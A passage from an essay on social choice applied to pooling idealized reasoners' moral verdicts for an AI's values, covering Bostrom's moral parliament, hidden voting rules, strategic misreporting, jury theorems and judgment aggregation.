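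### What a designer could hide

| What the designer tells Eve | What Eve doesn't know | When a misreport looks worthwhile to her |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule | The rule that really applies | When the false rule would reward it |
| A list of possible rules | Which of them applies | When it helps under enough of them |
| That someone will combine the answers | Anything about how | When it helps under the rules she thinks likely |
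| Only the question | That anyone else is answering | Never, if she thinks her answer stands alone |

Voters often know that someone will combine their answers, but not how. Elkind and Erdélyi give two examples in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*. A university department asks graduate students to rank the candidates for a job without telling them how the hiring committee reaches its decision. A conference chair asks reviewers to rank the undecided papers, perhaps before she has settled on a rule herself.

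The philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from people who they are, but not how their group makes its choice. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Without that knowledge, nobody can choose principles to favour herself. A veil like that would be useless here, because Eve has to know what she has concluded in order to report it.

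### The moral parliament's pretended lottery

Bostrom built a false rule into the moral parliament, an assembly of delegates who represent moral theories. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, he described the parliament as a kind of metaphor that he and Ord didn't think was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord later developed the idea.

In Bostrom's illustration, someone assigns a 10 percent probability to total utilitarianism, which requires her to maximize the total happiness in the world, and 90 percent to moral egoism, which requires her to look after herself. He expects her parliament to let her live selfishly but have her give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). But if the 90 egoist delegates know that the majority wins, they have no reason to concede anything to the 10 utilitarians.

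Bostrom therefore adds a trick in which the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Such delegates would have a reason to make a deal.

| Option | Value to egoist delegates | Value to utilitarian delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the income | 1 | 0 |
| Give a tenth to research | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Give everything to research | 0 | 1 |

Without a deal, the delegates expect a 90 percent chance that the person keeps everything and a 10 percent chance that she gives everything away. That is worth 0.9 to the egoists and 0.1 to the utilitarians. If all 100 delegates vote to give away a tenth, the egoists get 0.95 and the utilitarians 0.3, so both sides prefer the compromise.

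The parliament then takes whichever option has the most votes, "unbeknownst to the delegates". Here the compromise has all the votes, so a lottery would also have chosen it. If the talks had failed, a real lottery would have had a one in ten chance of making the person give everything away, and the hidden rule removes that risk. The egoists give up 0.05 to avert a danger that never existed, and this mistake gives the minority its influence.

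Newberry and Ord call the pretended procedure proportional chances voting. It differs from drawing a dictator at random because the delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may name a compromise. In their main example, Kira must choose among pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, 30 also count vertebrates and want the linguine, 10 count all animals and want the curry, and 20 object only to pork. Delegates who believe a lottery will decide the outcome try to bargain votes away from the dishes they find abhorrent. Newberry and Ord think the most likely result is the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

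Proponents of hiding the rule concede that a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. But the delegates are imaginary, so the modeller can stipulate what they believe, just as she stipulates how many there are. This defence is convincing for delegates who exist only to represent theories, but it needs more argument for simulated people designed to reason well.

Hiding the rule also works only if the delegates have something to trade. In a 2014 discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, titled *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one reader imagined a single decision between A and B. Just over half the delegates think A is slightly better, and the rest think it is vastly worse. A wins, because there is no compromise option and no other issue on which the minority could offer concessions.

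Two replies proposed hiding more from the delegates. The delegates might bargain before they know which decisions will come up, and so agree on a policy for all of them. Or the designer might add dummy bills that she never intends to carry out. Using dummy bills is closer to swindling the majority than to reaching a compromise, because the majority would give up A in return for votes that change nothing.

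Hiding the voting rule doesn't make delegates honest while they bargain, either. Another reader pointed out that a delegate who is nearly indifferent about a bill can get more in exchange for her vote by pretending to oppose it strongly. Someone answered that the designer could require delegates to reveal their true preferences. That would work, but it again stipulates sincerity.

### Announcing one rule and applying another

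Bostrom's lottery encourages compromise, so his delegates often vote for something other than their favourite. A designer who wants to learn their verdicts needs a different pretence. Newberry and Ord remark in a footnote that stipulated ignorance could also avoid the incentive to misrepresent preferences that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes. They don't work out the details, but one general approach would be to announce a rule that rewards honesty and then apply the rule the designer actually wants.

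Let g be the rule that the participants believe in and f the rule that the designer applies. Participants choose their reports with g in mind. If honesty is always their best strategy under g, they submit their true rankings, and the outcome is

f(P₁, …, Pₙ),

whatever rule f may be. The impossibility theorem still restricts g, but no outcome ever depends on g. And although f may be as manipulable as the Borda count, nobody knows that it is the rule to manipulate.

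Suppose the designer wants the honest average of the five verdicts on future generations, which is 35. She could announce that she will use the median and secretly take the average, but the median gives Eve no reason to be accurate, and a careless report of 100 would distort the average as much as a strategic one. It would be better to announce a random dictatorship. Each participant then does strictly best by submitting the figure they favour, so the reports average 35.

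When participants submit rankings, a designer who announces that she will adopt the first choice of one randomly drawn participant gives them no reason to rank their second and third choices carefully. She can instead announce that she will randomly draw one participant and two options, and adopt whichever option that participant ranks higher. Any pair might be drawn, so misplacing any option risks a worse result.

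Under this announcement, an option's chance of winning equals its share of all the Borda points. In the earlier Borda example with five participants, honest reports give A, B and C chances of 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15. If Ada moves C above B, she shifts a 1/15 chance of winning from B to C, which she likes less. So she reports honestly, and the designer picks B, the option with the most points. This is Bostrom's trick with Borda points in place of votes.

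The designer can even elicit how strongly participants feel. In the earlier case of ratings from 0 to 1, Ada valued the compromise B at 0.45 and Cleo valued it at 0.8, but Ada gained by rating it at 0. Suppose the designer now announces the following procedure:

1. Draw one of the two women, and a random number q between 0 and 1.
2. If she rated B above q, B wins.
3. Otherwise, her favourite wins with probability q and her least favourite with probability 1 − q.

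If the draw picks Ada, an honest rating gives her B exactly when B is worth more to her than the gamble. Honesty is then worth about 0.60 to her on average, while rating B at 0 is worth 0.50. Both women therefore report honestly, and the designer chooses B, as she intended.

This rule would be absurd to apply, since it could choose an option that everybody ranked last. It doesn't respect unanimity, so Hylland's theorem about lotteries doesn't cover it. But an announced rule doesn't have to be acceptable if nobody will apply it, so a designer who hides the real rule has far more freedom than one who has to keep her word, provided the participants believe her.

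### Eight good options and one terrible one

The delegates' false belief can also do harm. In the *Polymath-style attack* discussion, someone posting as Harras raises an objection about a large majority who see no need to coordinate.

Suppose 100 delegates are choosing among nine options. Eighty-eight of them are split into eight blocs of 11. Each bloc favours a different option from A1 to A8 but regards those eight options as nearly equivalent. The other 12 delegates favour X, which the 88 think is terrible.

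Suppose a delegate in the first bloc values A1 at 1, the other seven at 0.99 and X at 0. She believes X has a 12 percent chance however the 88 divide their votes among their own options. Moving her vote to A2 would leave that chance unchanged and make A1 slightly less likely, so she stays with A1. All 88 reason this way, so each of their options gets 11 votes and X wins with 12. If the delegates had known the true rule, two from other blocs could have prevented this by switching to A1.

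The lottery the delegates believed in would have chosen X only 12 percent of the time. The hidden rule is certain to choose X, even though it was supposed to remove the risk of choosing an option that almost everyone rejects. If the other delegates split into k equal blocs, X needs only slightly more than 1/(k + 1) of the delegates to win. That share could be very small if the options are plans for an AI, since most plans have many versions that differ only in detail.

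One reply was to hold votes only between two options. This handles the case, because X would lose to any of the other eight by 88 to 12. But choosing among nine options requires a series of votes, which gives delegates a reason to look ahead to later votes, even if they believe that each vote is a lottery.

In the two-round vote described earlier, Ada, Ben and Cleo choose between A and B, and the winner then faces C. Ada expects A to beat C with probability 1/3, since only she prefers A to C, and B to beat C with probability 2/3. A is worth 1 to her, B 0.9 and C 0, so she values a first-round win for A at 0.33 and one for B at 0.6. She therefore votes for B in the first round, although she prefers A.

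Another suggestion was approval voting. Whether it helps depends on which lottery the delegates believe in.

- They may think that an option's chance is its share of all approvals. If everyone approves one option, X's chance is 12/100. A delegate who also approves the other seven good options lowers it to 12/107, so she does. Once all 88 do the same, each good option has 88 approvals and X has 12.
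- They may think that the designer will draw one ballot and choose at random among the options approved on it. Approving A2 as well as A1 then only makes A1 less likely. Everyone approves a single option, and X wins by 12 to 11 as before.

Even under the first of these lotteries, a delegate's best ballot doesn't depend only on her verdict. She does best to approve every option that is better than the average result she expects, and that average depends on how the others vote.

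A further proposal was to eliminate options round by round and give the delegates a kind of amnesia, so that they always think they are voting on the issue for the only time. They then have no reason to look ahead. As the good options drop out, their supporters move to the remaining ones, and X eventually loses. (The designer has to remove tied options one at a time. If she removed every option tied for last place, all eight good options would go in the first round and leave X the winner.)

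Collecting full rankings is a simpler repair. If the designer announces that one delegate and two options will be drawn, the 88 honestly rank X last. Under the Borda count, X gets 96 points, while the other options average 438. So the objection defeats Bostrom's combination of a pretended lottery and a plurality vote, but not the general recipe.

A designer who hides the pooling rule needs one that works well on honest reports. Under plurality, for example, similar candidates can split the vote even when everyone is honest. Voters who know the rule often correct for this by voting strategically, but they can't if the rule is hidden.

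### Telling participants only that the rule is on a list

A designer who dislikes deceiving participants can truthfully tell them that she will use one of several rules, without saying which. Hiding even the tie-break has some effect. Ada's misreport under the Borda count relied on a tie-break that favoured A. If Ada doesn't know the tie-break, she can still produce the tie, but B might win it, as B would have if she had been honest.

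The philosophers Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, studied such secrets for 11 voting methods. Their voter knows exactly how everyone else has voted, like the last member of a hiring committee to speak, but doesn't know which method on a list will decide. This is a useful test for idealized reasoners, who may know a great deal about each other. They distinguish three standards a voter might apply before misreporting:

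- **Sure manipulation:** the misreport improves the result under every method on the list.
- **Safe manipulation:** it improves the result under at least one method and makes it no worse under any.
- **Expected manipulation:** it is more likely to improve the result than to worsen it, given how probable she thinks each method is.

With three candidates and four voters, the Borda count lets some voter gain by misreporting in 25 percent of all possible combinations of rankings. Under strict Nanson, which repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, the figure is 15 percent. When voters know only that one of these two methods will apply, no combination allows a sure gain. Holliday and Pacuit proved that the same holds for three candidates and any larger number of voters.

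In one example, Ada ranks the candidates A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; Cleo ranks them C, A, B; and Dan ranks them C, B, A.

| Ada's report | Borda points for A, B, C | Result under Borda | Result under strict Nanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 3, 4, 5 | C wins | B and C tie |
| B, A, C | 2, 5, 5 | B and C tie | B and C tie |

Under the Borda count, Ada gains by misreporting because it turns a win for C into a tie between B and C, which she prefers. Strict Nanson removes A whichever ranking she submits, leaving B and C with two supporters each, so misreporting does not change the result.

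Ada's misreport may not help her, but it does no harm, so it is a safe manipulation, and she has reason to try it unless she minds lying. Holliday and Pacuit think the sure standard suits voters for whom insincerity has a downside, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues who know their real views. They think it is too much to hope that any reasonable method could eliminate safe manipulation.

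Uncertainty about the voting method can even make safe manipulation more common. One of the 11 methods, Hare, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes until someone has a majority. With three candidates and seven voters, a voter who is unsure whether Borda or Hare applies can safely misreport in more cases than a voter who knows the method. A misreport that helps under one method and does nothing under the other is still worthwhile, so an unsure voter can have opportunities from both methods.

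Uncertainty about the pooling method deters misreporting better when a misreport that helps under one possible method hurts under another. In one five-voter case, a voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A considers reporting B, A, C. Under Hare, this makes her second choice win instead of her last, but under Borda it makes her last choice win instead of her first. If she thinks the two methods equally likely, the misreport is as likely to hurt as to help. Adding more possible methods doesn't always strengthen the deterrent. The Baldwin method, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, gives the same results as Hare in this case, so adding it means the misreport helps under two of the three methods.

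The figure of zero also depends on how voters compare sets of tied winners. Holliday and Pacuit used a cautious comparison, in which one set is better than another only if no candidate in the first is worse than any candidate in the second. An optimistic voter, who compares only the best candidate in each set, can find a sure gain from misreporting in a five-voter case even when she doesn't know which of Borda, strict Nanson and two related methods applies.

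More candidates weaken the protection further. With four candidates and four voters, Holliday and Pacuit found a case in which a single misreport improves the result under 10 of the 11 methods, so hiding which of those 10 is in use would not prevent it. They proved that similar cases exist with arbitrarily many candidates and voters. An open question about what an AI should value would have far more than three possible answers.

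Keeping the method secret also gives the designer a chance to cheat. Holliday and Pacuit say that the chair of a hiring committee should fix the method before seeing the votes, so that she can't pick whichever one elects her own favourite. She can then reveal the method after the vote and use it to explain the result. Committee members who wanted less strategic voting might agree to this arrangement in advance, but they could hardly agree to Bostrom's trick, which depends on their believing something false.

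Elkind and Erdélyi asked how hard it is to compute a ballot that makes one's favourite win under every rule on the list. For a single voter and most familiar rules, not knowing which rule applies adds almost no difficulty. The voter puts her favourite first and fills each lower place with any candidate who wouldn't overtake the favourite from there. With several rules, she makes that check under each of them.

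This method fails for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round. Elkind and Erdélyi proved that finding a ballot that works under both this rule and Borda is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a procedure that solves all large cases quickly. But finding one that works under the single transferable vote alone is also NP-complete, so hiding the rule isn't what makes the problem hard. They did construct two rules that are easy to manipulate separately but hard together. Each rule has a trapdoor, an arrangement of three particular candidates on a ballot that makes the voter's first choice win, and no ballot can contain both arrangements. They acknowledge that these rules are not very natural.

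For groups of voters, a longer list of possible rules can make the calculation easier. Deciding whether a group can make its favourite win under both plurality and Borda is NP-complete, but there is a fast way to decide whether it can do so under every rule that gives points by rank, including these two. The group will succeed less often, since it has to satisfy more rules. So a designer can't rely on uncertainty about the rule to make misreports hard to find, even if participants have limited computing power.

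### Hiding that anyone pools the answers

The designer can also give each participant only the question. HCH would make this easy, because the designer could put the same question to each person's tree without mentioning the others. The person at the top of each tree would then have no voting rule to think about, and the designer wouldn't have to lie or check how people would behave under a false rule.

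If the pooling rule is hidden, participants' reports will depend on what they think their answers are for. If Eve thinks her answer is only for information, she has no reason to misstate it, but she may also have little reason to think carefully about it. If she thinks it will decide the outcome, she will name the result she wants. But that result may differ from the one she would argue for as one participant among several, because she thinks it wrong to impose her view on people who disagree.

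Suppose all five participants believe they are deciding alone, guess that people's views average 35, and move their reports halfway towards that figure out of respect for the others. Their verdicts of 0, 10, 50, 55 and 60 become reports of 17.5, 22.5, 42.5, 45 and 47.5. The average is still 35, but the median falls from 50 to 42.5. A designer who takes the median counts both each participant's concession to the others and the others' own reports.

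Eve sincerely concludes that 47.5 is the right share for one person to impose on everyone, so nobody has misreported anything. To get 60 from her, the designer would have to ask what share she thinks is right when she sets other people's views aside, and that wording would give her a reason to suspect that other people are answering too.

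## Whether the participants want different outcomes

Eve exaggerates because she wants a share near 60 percent and most of the others want less. If all five instead wanted whatever share would do the most good, and disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, Eve would gain nothing by pushing the result away from the truth. Participants have a *common interest* when they would all rank the outcomes the same way if they knew the facts.

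Some idealized reasoners could be in that position. A designer might run HCH many times for the same Hugh, let each tree explore different arguments, and pool the answers. Every Hugh would start out caring about the same things, but some would find arguments that others missed.

### When everyone is after the right answer

The case for pooling such answers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is better. The majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently, are each right more than half the time, and vote for the option they believe is better. Five voters who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 84 percent of the time. Schamberger (2021) reports in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that 600 voters who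 are each right 55 percent of the time do so more than 99 percent of the time. If voters are right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Condorcet's theorem assumes honest votes. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that its favorable conclusion about group accuracy can still hold under strategic voting when voters share an aim. Among all the plans the group could use to turn its evidence into votes, one has the best expected result. If one voter could do better by departing from that plan, everyone else would do better too, since they all want the same thing, and the plan wouldn't have been the best. So the best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, whatever the voting rule. Honest voting is one of the available plans, so the best equilibrium is at least as good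 as honest voting.

The best plan may still require some voters to misreport. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that honest voting by everyone may not be an equilibrium even when all voters want the better option. This is because a vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and an even split is itself evidence about which option is better.

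Suppose the five participants vote on whether an AI should carry out a plan that is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. They consider approving a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one equally bad. Each participant independently has a 60 percent chance of spotting a flaw if there is one, and a 10 percent chance of thinking she sees one if there isn't. Eve sees no flaw, so on her own evidence the plan is probably sound, and if she is honest she votes for it.

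Her vote changes the result only if two of the other four saw a flaw and two did not. That pattern is about seven times as likely if the flaw is real, because false alarms are rare:

(0.6² × 0.4²) / (0.1² × 0.9²) ≈ 7.1.

Her own failure to see a flaw is evidence against one, but it multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The two pieces of evidence together make a flaw about three times as likely as not. Her vote matters only in this case, and here she should vote against the plan, so she does best to vote against it whatever she sees.

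| How the group decides | Flawed plan goes ahead | Sound plan rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all honest | 32% | 1% | 16% |
| Majority vote, Eve always votes against | 18% | 5% | 12% |
| Two votes against are enough, all honest | 9% | 8% | 8% |

Eve's misreport helps everyone, because a simple majority requires too many sightings to reject a plan. She votes against the plan regardless of her own evidence, so two sightings among the other four are enough to reject it. The designer could instead correct the rule by letting any two votes against a plan block it. This would work better because the group would also use Eve's evidence, and honest voting would be an equilibrium.

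Correcting a poor rule by misreporting takes some coordination. If Dan also misreported, as Eve does, the average error would rise to 17 percent, slightly worse than if everybody had been honest. If Cleo joined them, no plan would ever go ahead. McLennan's result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but the participants may not find it.

A designer who wants only a good decision can welcome Eve's vote, but because she votes against every plan, her vote can't also serve as a record of what she concluded. This problem disappears if idealization gives all the participants the same complete information, because reasoners with a common aim and the same evidence have no private information to pool.

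### Juries that must be unanimous

A unanimity rule gives voters a stronger reason to discount their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant under this rule. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes a juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent. Her vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. If the others have evidence that she lacks, she may conclude that she shouldn't vote to acquit.

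Five jurors each receive a clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and the jurors consider a wrong conviction and a wrong acquittal equally bad. One juror, Eve, has a clue that points to innocence. If the other four vote honestly and all vote to convict, their clues outweigh hers and the defendant is 93 percent likely to be guilty, so she should vote to convict. But if the others always voted to convict, their votes would contain no information, and Eve should follow her own clue. In the symmetric equilibrium, which lies between these cases, jurors with a guilty clue always vote to convict, and jurors with an innocent clue do so 58 percent of the time.

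| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest | 16% | 16% |
| Unanimity, honest | 0.2% | 83% |
| Unanimity, strategic | 18% | 49% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts slightly more innocent defendants than a simple majority does and lets three times as many guilty ones go. The rule is meant to protect the innocent, but with twelve jurors the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises to 21 percent. Strategic voting still lowers the average error under unanimity from the 42 percent that honest voting would produce to 33 percent. A single juror deciding alone would do better than either, with an error of 30 percent.

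*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. People voted in groups of three or six, under a rule that required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction, and some groups deliberated first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the people whose private clue pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as the theory predicts.

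The group verdicts fit the theory less well. McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, an earlier version of the same work, reported that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. They could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better vote but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction, while under majority rule the other votes can outweigh it. This result gives a designer little reassurance, because idealized reasoners would make fewer mistakes and so might behave more like the jurors in the theory than the laboratory participants did.

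The theory also leaves out the fact that real jurors talk to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication among jurors, or the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Jurors who want the same result have good reason to share their clues truthfully, and can then all vote the same way. A designer who is confident that her participants have a common interest should therefore let them exchange evidence before they report. If their interests conflict, they can use the exchange to mislead each other.

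### Verdicts on linked questions

Participants may also have to answer several questions at once, where some answers follow from others. Endriss (2016) opens *Judgment Aggregation* with a well-known example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, he is liable if and only if the document was a binding contract and he broke the promise in it.

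| Judge | Binding contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judy | Yes | No | No |
| Jules | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The court can avoid this by voting on the two premises and inferring the conclusion, which makes the defendant liable, or by voting only on the conclusion, which clears him.

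Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Jules cares only about clearing the defendant. He thinks there was no contract, but Joe and Judy outvote him on that. If he honestly says that there was a breach, the defendant is liable. So he denies the breach, the court finds by two votes to one that there was none, and the defendant is not liable. Judy could have achieved the same result by denying that there was a contract.

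Idealized reasoners could also misreport their views to get the outcome they want. Suppose they vote on whether insects can suffer and on whether that suffering would outweigh the benefits of farming them. A reasoner who thinks insects suffer, but that the benefits are greater, might try to keep the farms open by voting that insects can't suffer. If the group adopted that answer and an AI used it in other decisions, the AI would treat insects as unable to suffer there too.

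In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List worked out which rules prevent such misreports. They assumed that a participant never likes a set of group answers less when it agrees with her on more questions and disagrees on no new ones. If participants may hold any consistent and complete set of answers, a rule is then strategy-proof exactly when it has two properties:

- **Independence:** the group's answer to each question depends only on the participants' answers to that question.
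- **Monotonicity:** extra support for an answer the group accepts never makes the group reject it.

Under such a rule, Jules's answer about the breach affects only the group's answer about the breach, and a false answer there can only move the group away from his view. Voting on the premises violates independence, because when Jules changed his answer about the breach, the group's answer about liability changed even though no judge had changed their mind about liability.

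Voting on the conclusion alone is strategy-proof but leaves the premises undecided. Taking a majority vote on every question is also strategy-proof, but it can produce contradictions, as it did here. Dietrich and List proved that for a large class of linked questions, one participant dictates every answer under any strategy-proof rule that always gives complete and consistent answers and can answer each question either way.

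This theorem covers cases like the court's only if the participants also judge the link between premises and conclusion. If everyone takes the legal doctrine for granted, the court can avoid the problem by answering yes to a question only when all three judges say yes. No judge can gain by lying under this rule, and the answers never conflict, though the court will say no to nearly everything in dispute. The rule fails if the judges can reject the doctrine. Suppose one of them does, and both premises and the conclusion also lack unanimous support. The court then answers no to all four questions. But if there was no contract, no breach and no liability, the doctrine holds in this case, so the court can't consistently reject it. In moral questions, people often disagree most about how the premises bear on the conclusion.

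Whether a premise vote is safe from misreporting depends on what the participants want. Dietrich and List call a person reason-oriented if she cares only about the group's answers on the premises, and outcome-oriented if she cares only about its answer on the conclusion. The premise vote is strategy-proof when participants are reason-oriented, because it settles each premise by a separate majority vote. Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people who have discussed a question together to care about the reasons, while economists more often expect them to care about the outcome. A participant who believes that the AI will act only on the conclusion has an obvious motive to be outcome-oriented.

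When participants care only about the outcome, having them vote on the premises doesn't improve the conclusion. Whatever the others do, Judy and Jules each do best to deny both premises, and Joe does best to affirm both. The defendant is found not liable, as he would have been if the court had voted only on liability. Dietrich and List proved that the two procedures always have equilibria that reach the same conclusion. The only difference is that the premise vote also leaves a false record, in which the court finds that there was no contract and no breach, although most of the judges believed there was a contract and most believed there was a breach.

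When judges vote honestly, voting on the premises can be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70 percent of the time, independently, and both premises are true, so the defendant is liable. A vote on the premises finds the defendant liable 61 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 49 percent of the time. If only one premise is true, the conclusion vote is more accurate, at 89 percent to 83 percent. A designer who chooses the conclusion vote to guard against misreporting may therefore have to accept less accuracy.

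All of these results also assume that people want the group to agree with them. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet, but doesn't want a committee to say so because that would lead to higher taxes. No rule that responds to his answer gives him a reason to state his belief, not even a dictatorship in which he is the dictator. Christiano's virtual human, who knows that an AI will pursue whatever he reports as his values, could be in much the same position.

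Designers can settle for partial protection against misreporting. The Kemeny rule chooses the consistent set of answers that has the fewest total disagreements with the participants' answers. *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) describes a bribery trial in which the judges' answers have the same pattern as Joe's, Judy's and Jules's. For these answers, the rule returns a three-way tie between the judges' own sets of answers. *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan and Endriss, 2020) proves that under the Kemeny rule and several related rules, nobody gains by misreporting if the majority's answers are consistent either before or after the misreport.

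If Jules denies the breach, for instance, the majority's answers become consistent and match Judy's. Her answers differ from his on two questions, so he is no better off than with the tie. But this comparison counts every question equally, as Botan and Endriss assume. If Jules cares only about liability, he has turned a tie that might have gone against him into a certain win.

The contradiction disappears when the judges see the case along a single dimension, meaning that they can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the middle one is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are the same as hers and must be consistent. Joe, Judy and Jules cannot be lined up this way. None of them can stand in the middle, because each disagrees with both of the others on one question.

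### Whether reflection reduces conflict

Some theorists of deliberative democracy hope that discussion can bring about this kind of order. People who talk a question through may still disagree about the answer but come to agree on what the question is mainly about, such as cost or fairness. Their preferences could then become single-peaked, and the median rule would give them no reason to misreport.

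Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this hope in 2013 with data from deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings of the policy options were single-peaked along one common line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues less prominent in public debate and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement on the best policy did not generally increase, so the rise was not just a result of people adopting the same view.

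Even a partial rise is useful under the median rule, because each additional participant whose preferences are single-peaked along the designer's line is one fewer who might gain by lying. But the designer has to choose the line before anyone reports, whereas the researchers could look for the line that best fitted the rankings. The citizens also deliberated only briefly, about a few policies drawn up by others. Participants deciding what an AI should value would face far more options.

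It isn't clear what these results imply for idealized reasoners. These reasoners have far more time to deliberate than citizens at a poll, and the people who deliberated best moved furthest towards a common line. But deliberation had less effect on issues people already knew well, and an idealized reasoner would know every issue well.

Reflection may also move people's views further apart. Suppose that before idealization the five participants would have said 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent for future generations, mostly because they had never examined the question and a moderate figure seemed safe. Ada then works out why she favours anyone at all, and decides that she owes nothing to people who don't yet exist. Eve decides that a person's date of birth can't matter morally. Each has become more consistent, and their verdicts are now 0 and 60. Ordinary people also share habits, institutions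 and a wish to get along with their neighbours, which keep their opinions closer together than their principles would. A designer who removes these influences as distortions may also remove much of the agreement. And if Carlsmith is right that the order in which a person reads books can change their conclusions, even participants who began with the same views could end up far apart.

### Whether there is a common truth to track

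Those who expect convergence often think that moral questions have true answers, which better reasoners are more likely to find. If so, a pool of moral verdicts might be something like a jury. Schamberger argues that the record of actual democracies counts against this view. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If legislators were even slightly better than chance at finding these truths, and Condorcet's other conditions held, legislatures around the world should reach strikingly similar decisions. But they disagree about same-sex marriage, euthanasia, drugs, welfare and market regulation, and many reverse their economic policies when governments change.

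A realist can reply that the right policy differs between countries because their circumstances differ. Schamberger answers with a thought experiment in which members of the British parliament and the United States Congress swap seats for some years. They already know each other's countries well from living there, and they and their families will settle there permanently, so they will live with the results of their decisions. He expects the British politicians to spend more on health care and less on the military, and the Americans to do the reverse in Britain. If he is right, most of the difference in policy comes from the legislators' views rather than their countries' circumstances.

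The argument has less force against idealized reasoners. Legislators are busy, partisan and anxious about re-election, and idealization is meant to remove these influences. Legislators could be widely mistaken even if there is a truth that better reasoners would find. But Schamberger also notes that eminent philosophers and economists persistently disagree about how to distribute wealth and regulate markets, and these experts are closer to idealized reasoners than most people are.

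He considers two other accounts of what makes a political decision correct. It might be the decision that a community's prevailing values recommend, or the one that is right from the majority's point of view. Voters can then find out the correct answer fairly easily, for example by reading opinion polls, but many aren't trying to. Some vote for what the majority wants, some for the national interest, some by conscience and some with their party, so adding up their votes doesn't show what they think about any single question. A designer risks the same problem if she asks idealized reasoners what is right and lets each decide whether that means right by its own values or by everyone's.

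If idealizing subjectivism is right, there may be no common truth. Ada's verdict of 0 and Eve's of 60 can each be correct relative to the person who reached it, and neither verdict gives the other person a reason to reconsider. The jury theorems don't apply to them, even though both may have reasoned perfectly.

Belief in a common truth doesn't guarantee honesty either, because Eve may be sure that she has found it. What matters is how far she treats the other verdicts as evidence. If she thinks all five participants are equally reliable, and that their errors tend to cancel, the average of 35 is her own best estimate once she has learned the verdicts. Exaggerating would move the result away from it, so she reports 60. Now suppose she thinks her own judgment deserves twice the weight of anyone else's. Her best estimate becomes

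(0 + 10 + 50 + 55 + 2 × 60) / 6 ≈ 39,

and to bring the plain average up to that figure she has to report about 81. If she gives the others no weight at all, she submits 100, just as she would if she believed in no common truth and simply wanted 60.

To find out whether the participants want different outcomes on a particular question, a designer could give each of them the others' evidence and arguments, in a setting where their answers decide nothing, and ask again. If the five verdicts then agree, the participants had a common interest, and the designer can choose her rule for accuracy. If Ada stays at 0 and Eve at 60, and neither can point to a fact or an argument that the other has missed, they want different outcomes. The designer should then ask the participants to rank other possible shares, to check whether their preferences are single-peaked and so whether the median is safe to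 use.

The participants' verdicts might also agree because they defer to each other or all heard the same persuasive argument first. The designer could check for this by giving separate copies of Eve the same material in different orders. If some copies conclude 20 and others 60, the agreement among the five may be due more to the order of discussion than to anything they all want.

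## Whether a participant could find a profitable misreport

Participants who want different outcomes have a motive to misreport, but they also need an opportunity and have to recognize it. Ada gained under the Borda count only because she knew everyone else's ranking and could see that one change would produce a tie. Such opportunities might be rare, hard to compute, impossible to spot without knowing the other reports, or too small to matter in a large group. Idealization removes the obstacles that come from a voter's own limits, but not those that come from the arithmetic of the rule.

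### How often an opportunity arises

Researchers usually assume that each participant is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. They then find the share of all possible combinations of rankings, called profiles, in which someone could gain by misreporting.

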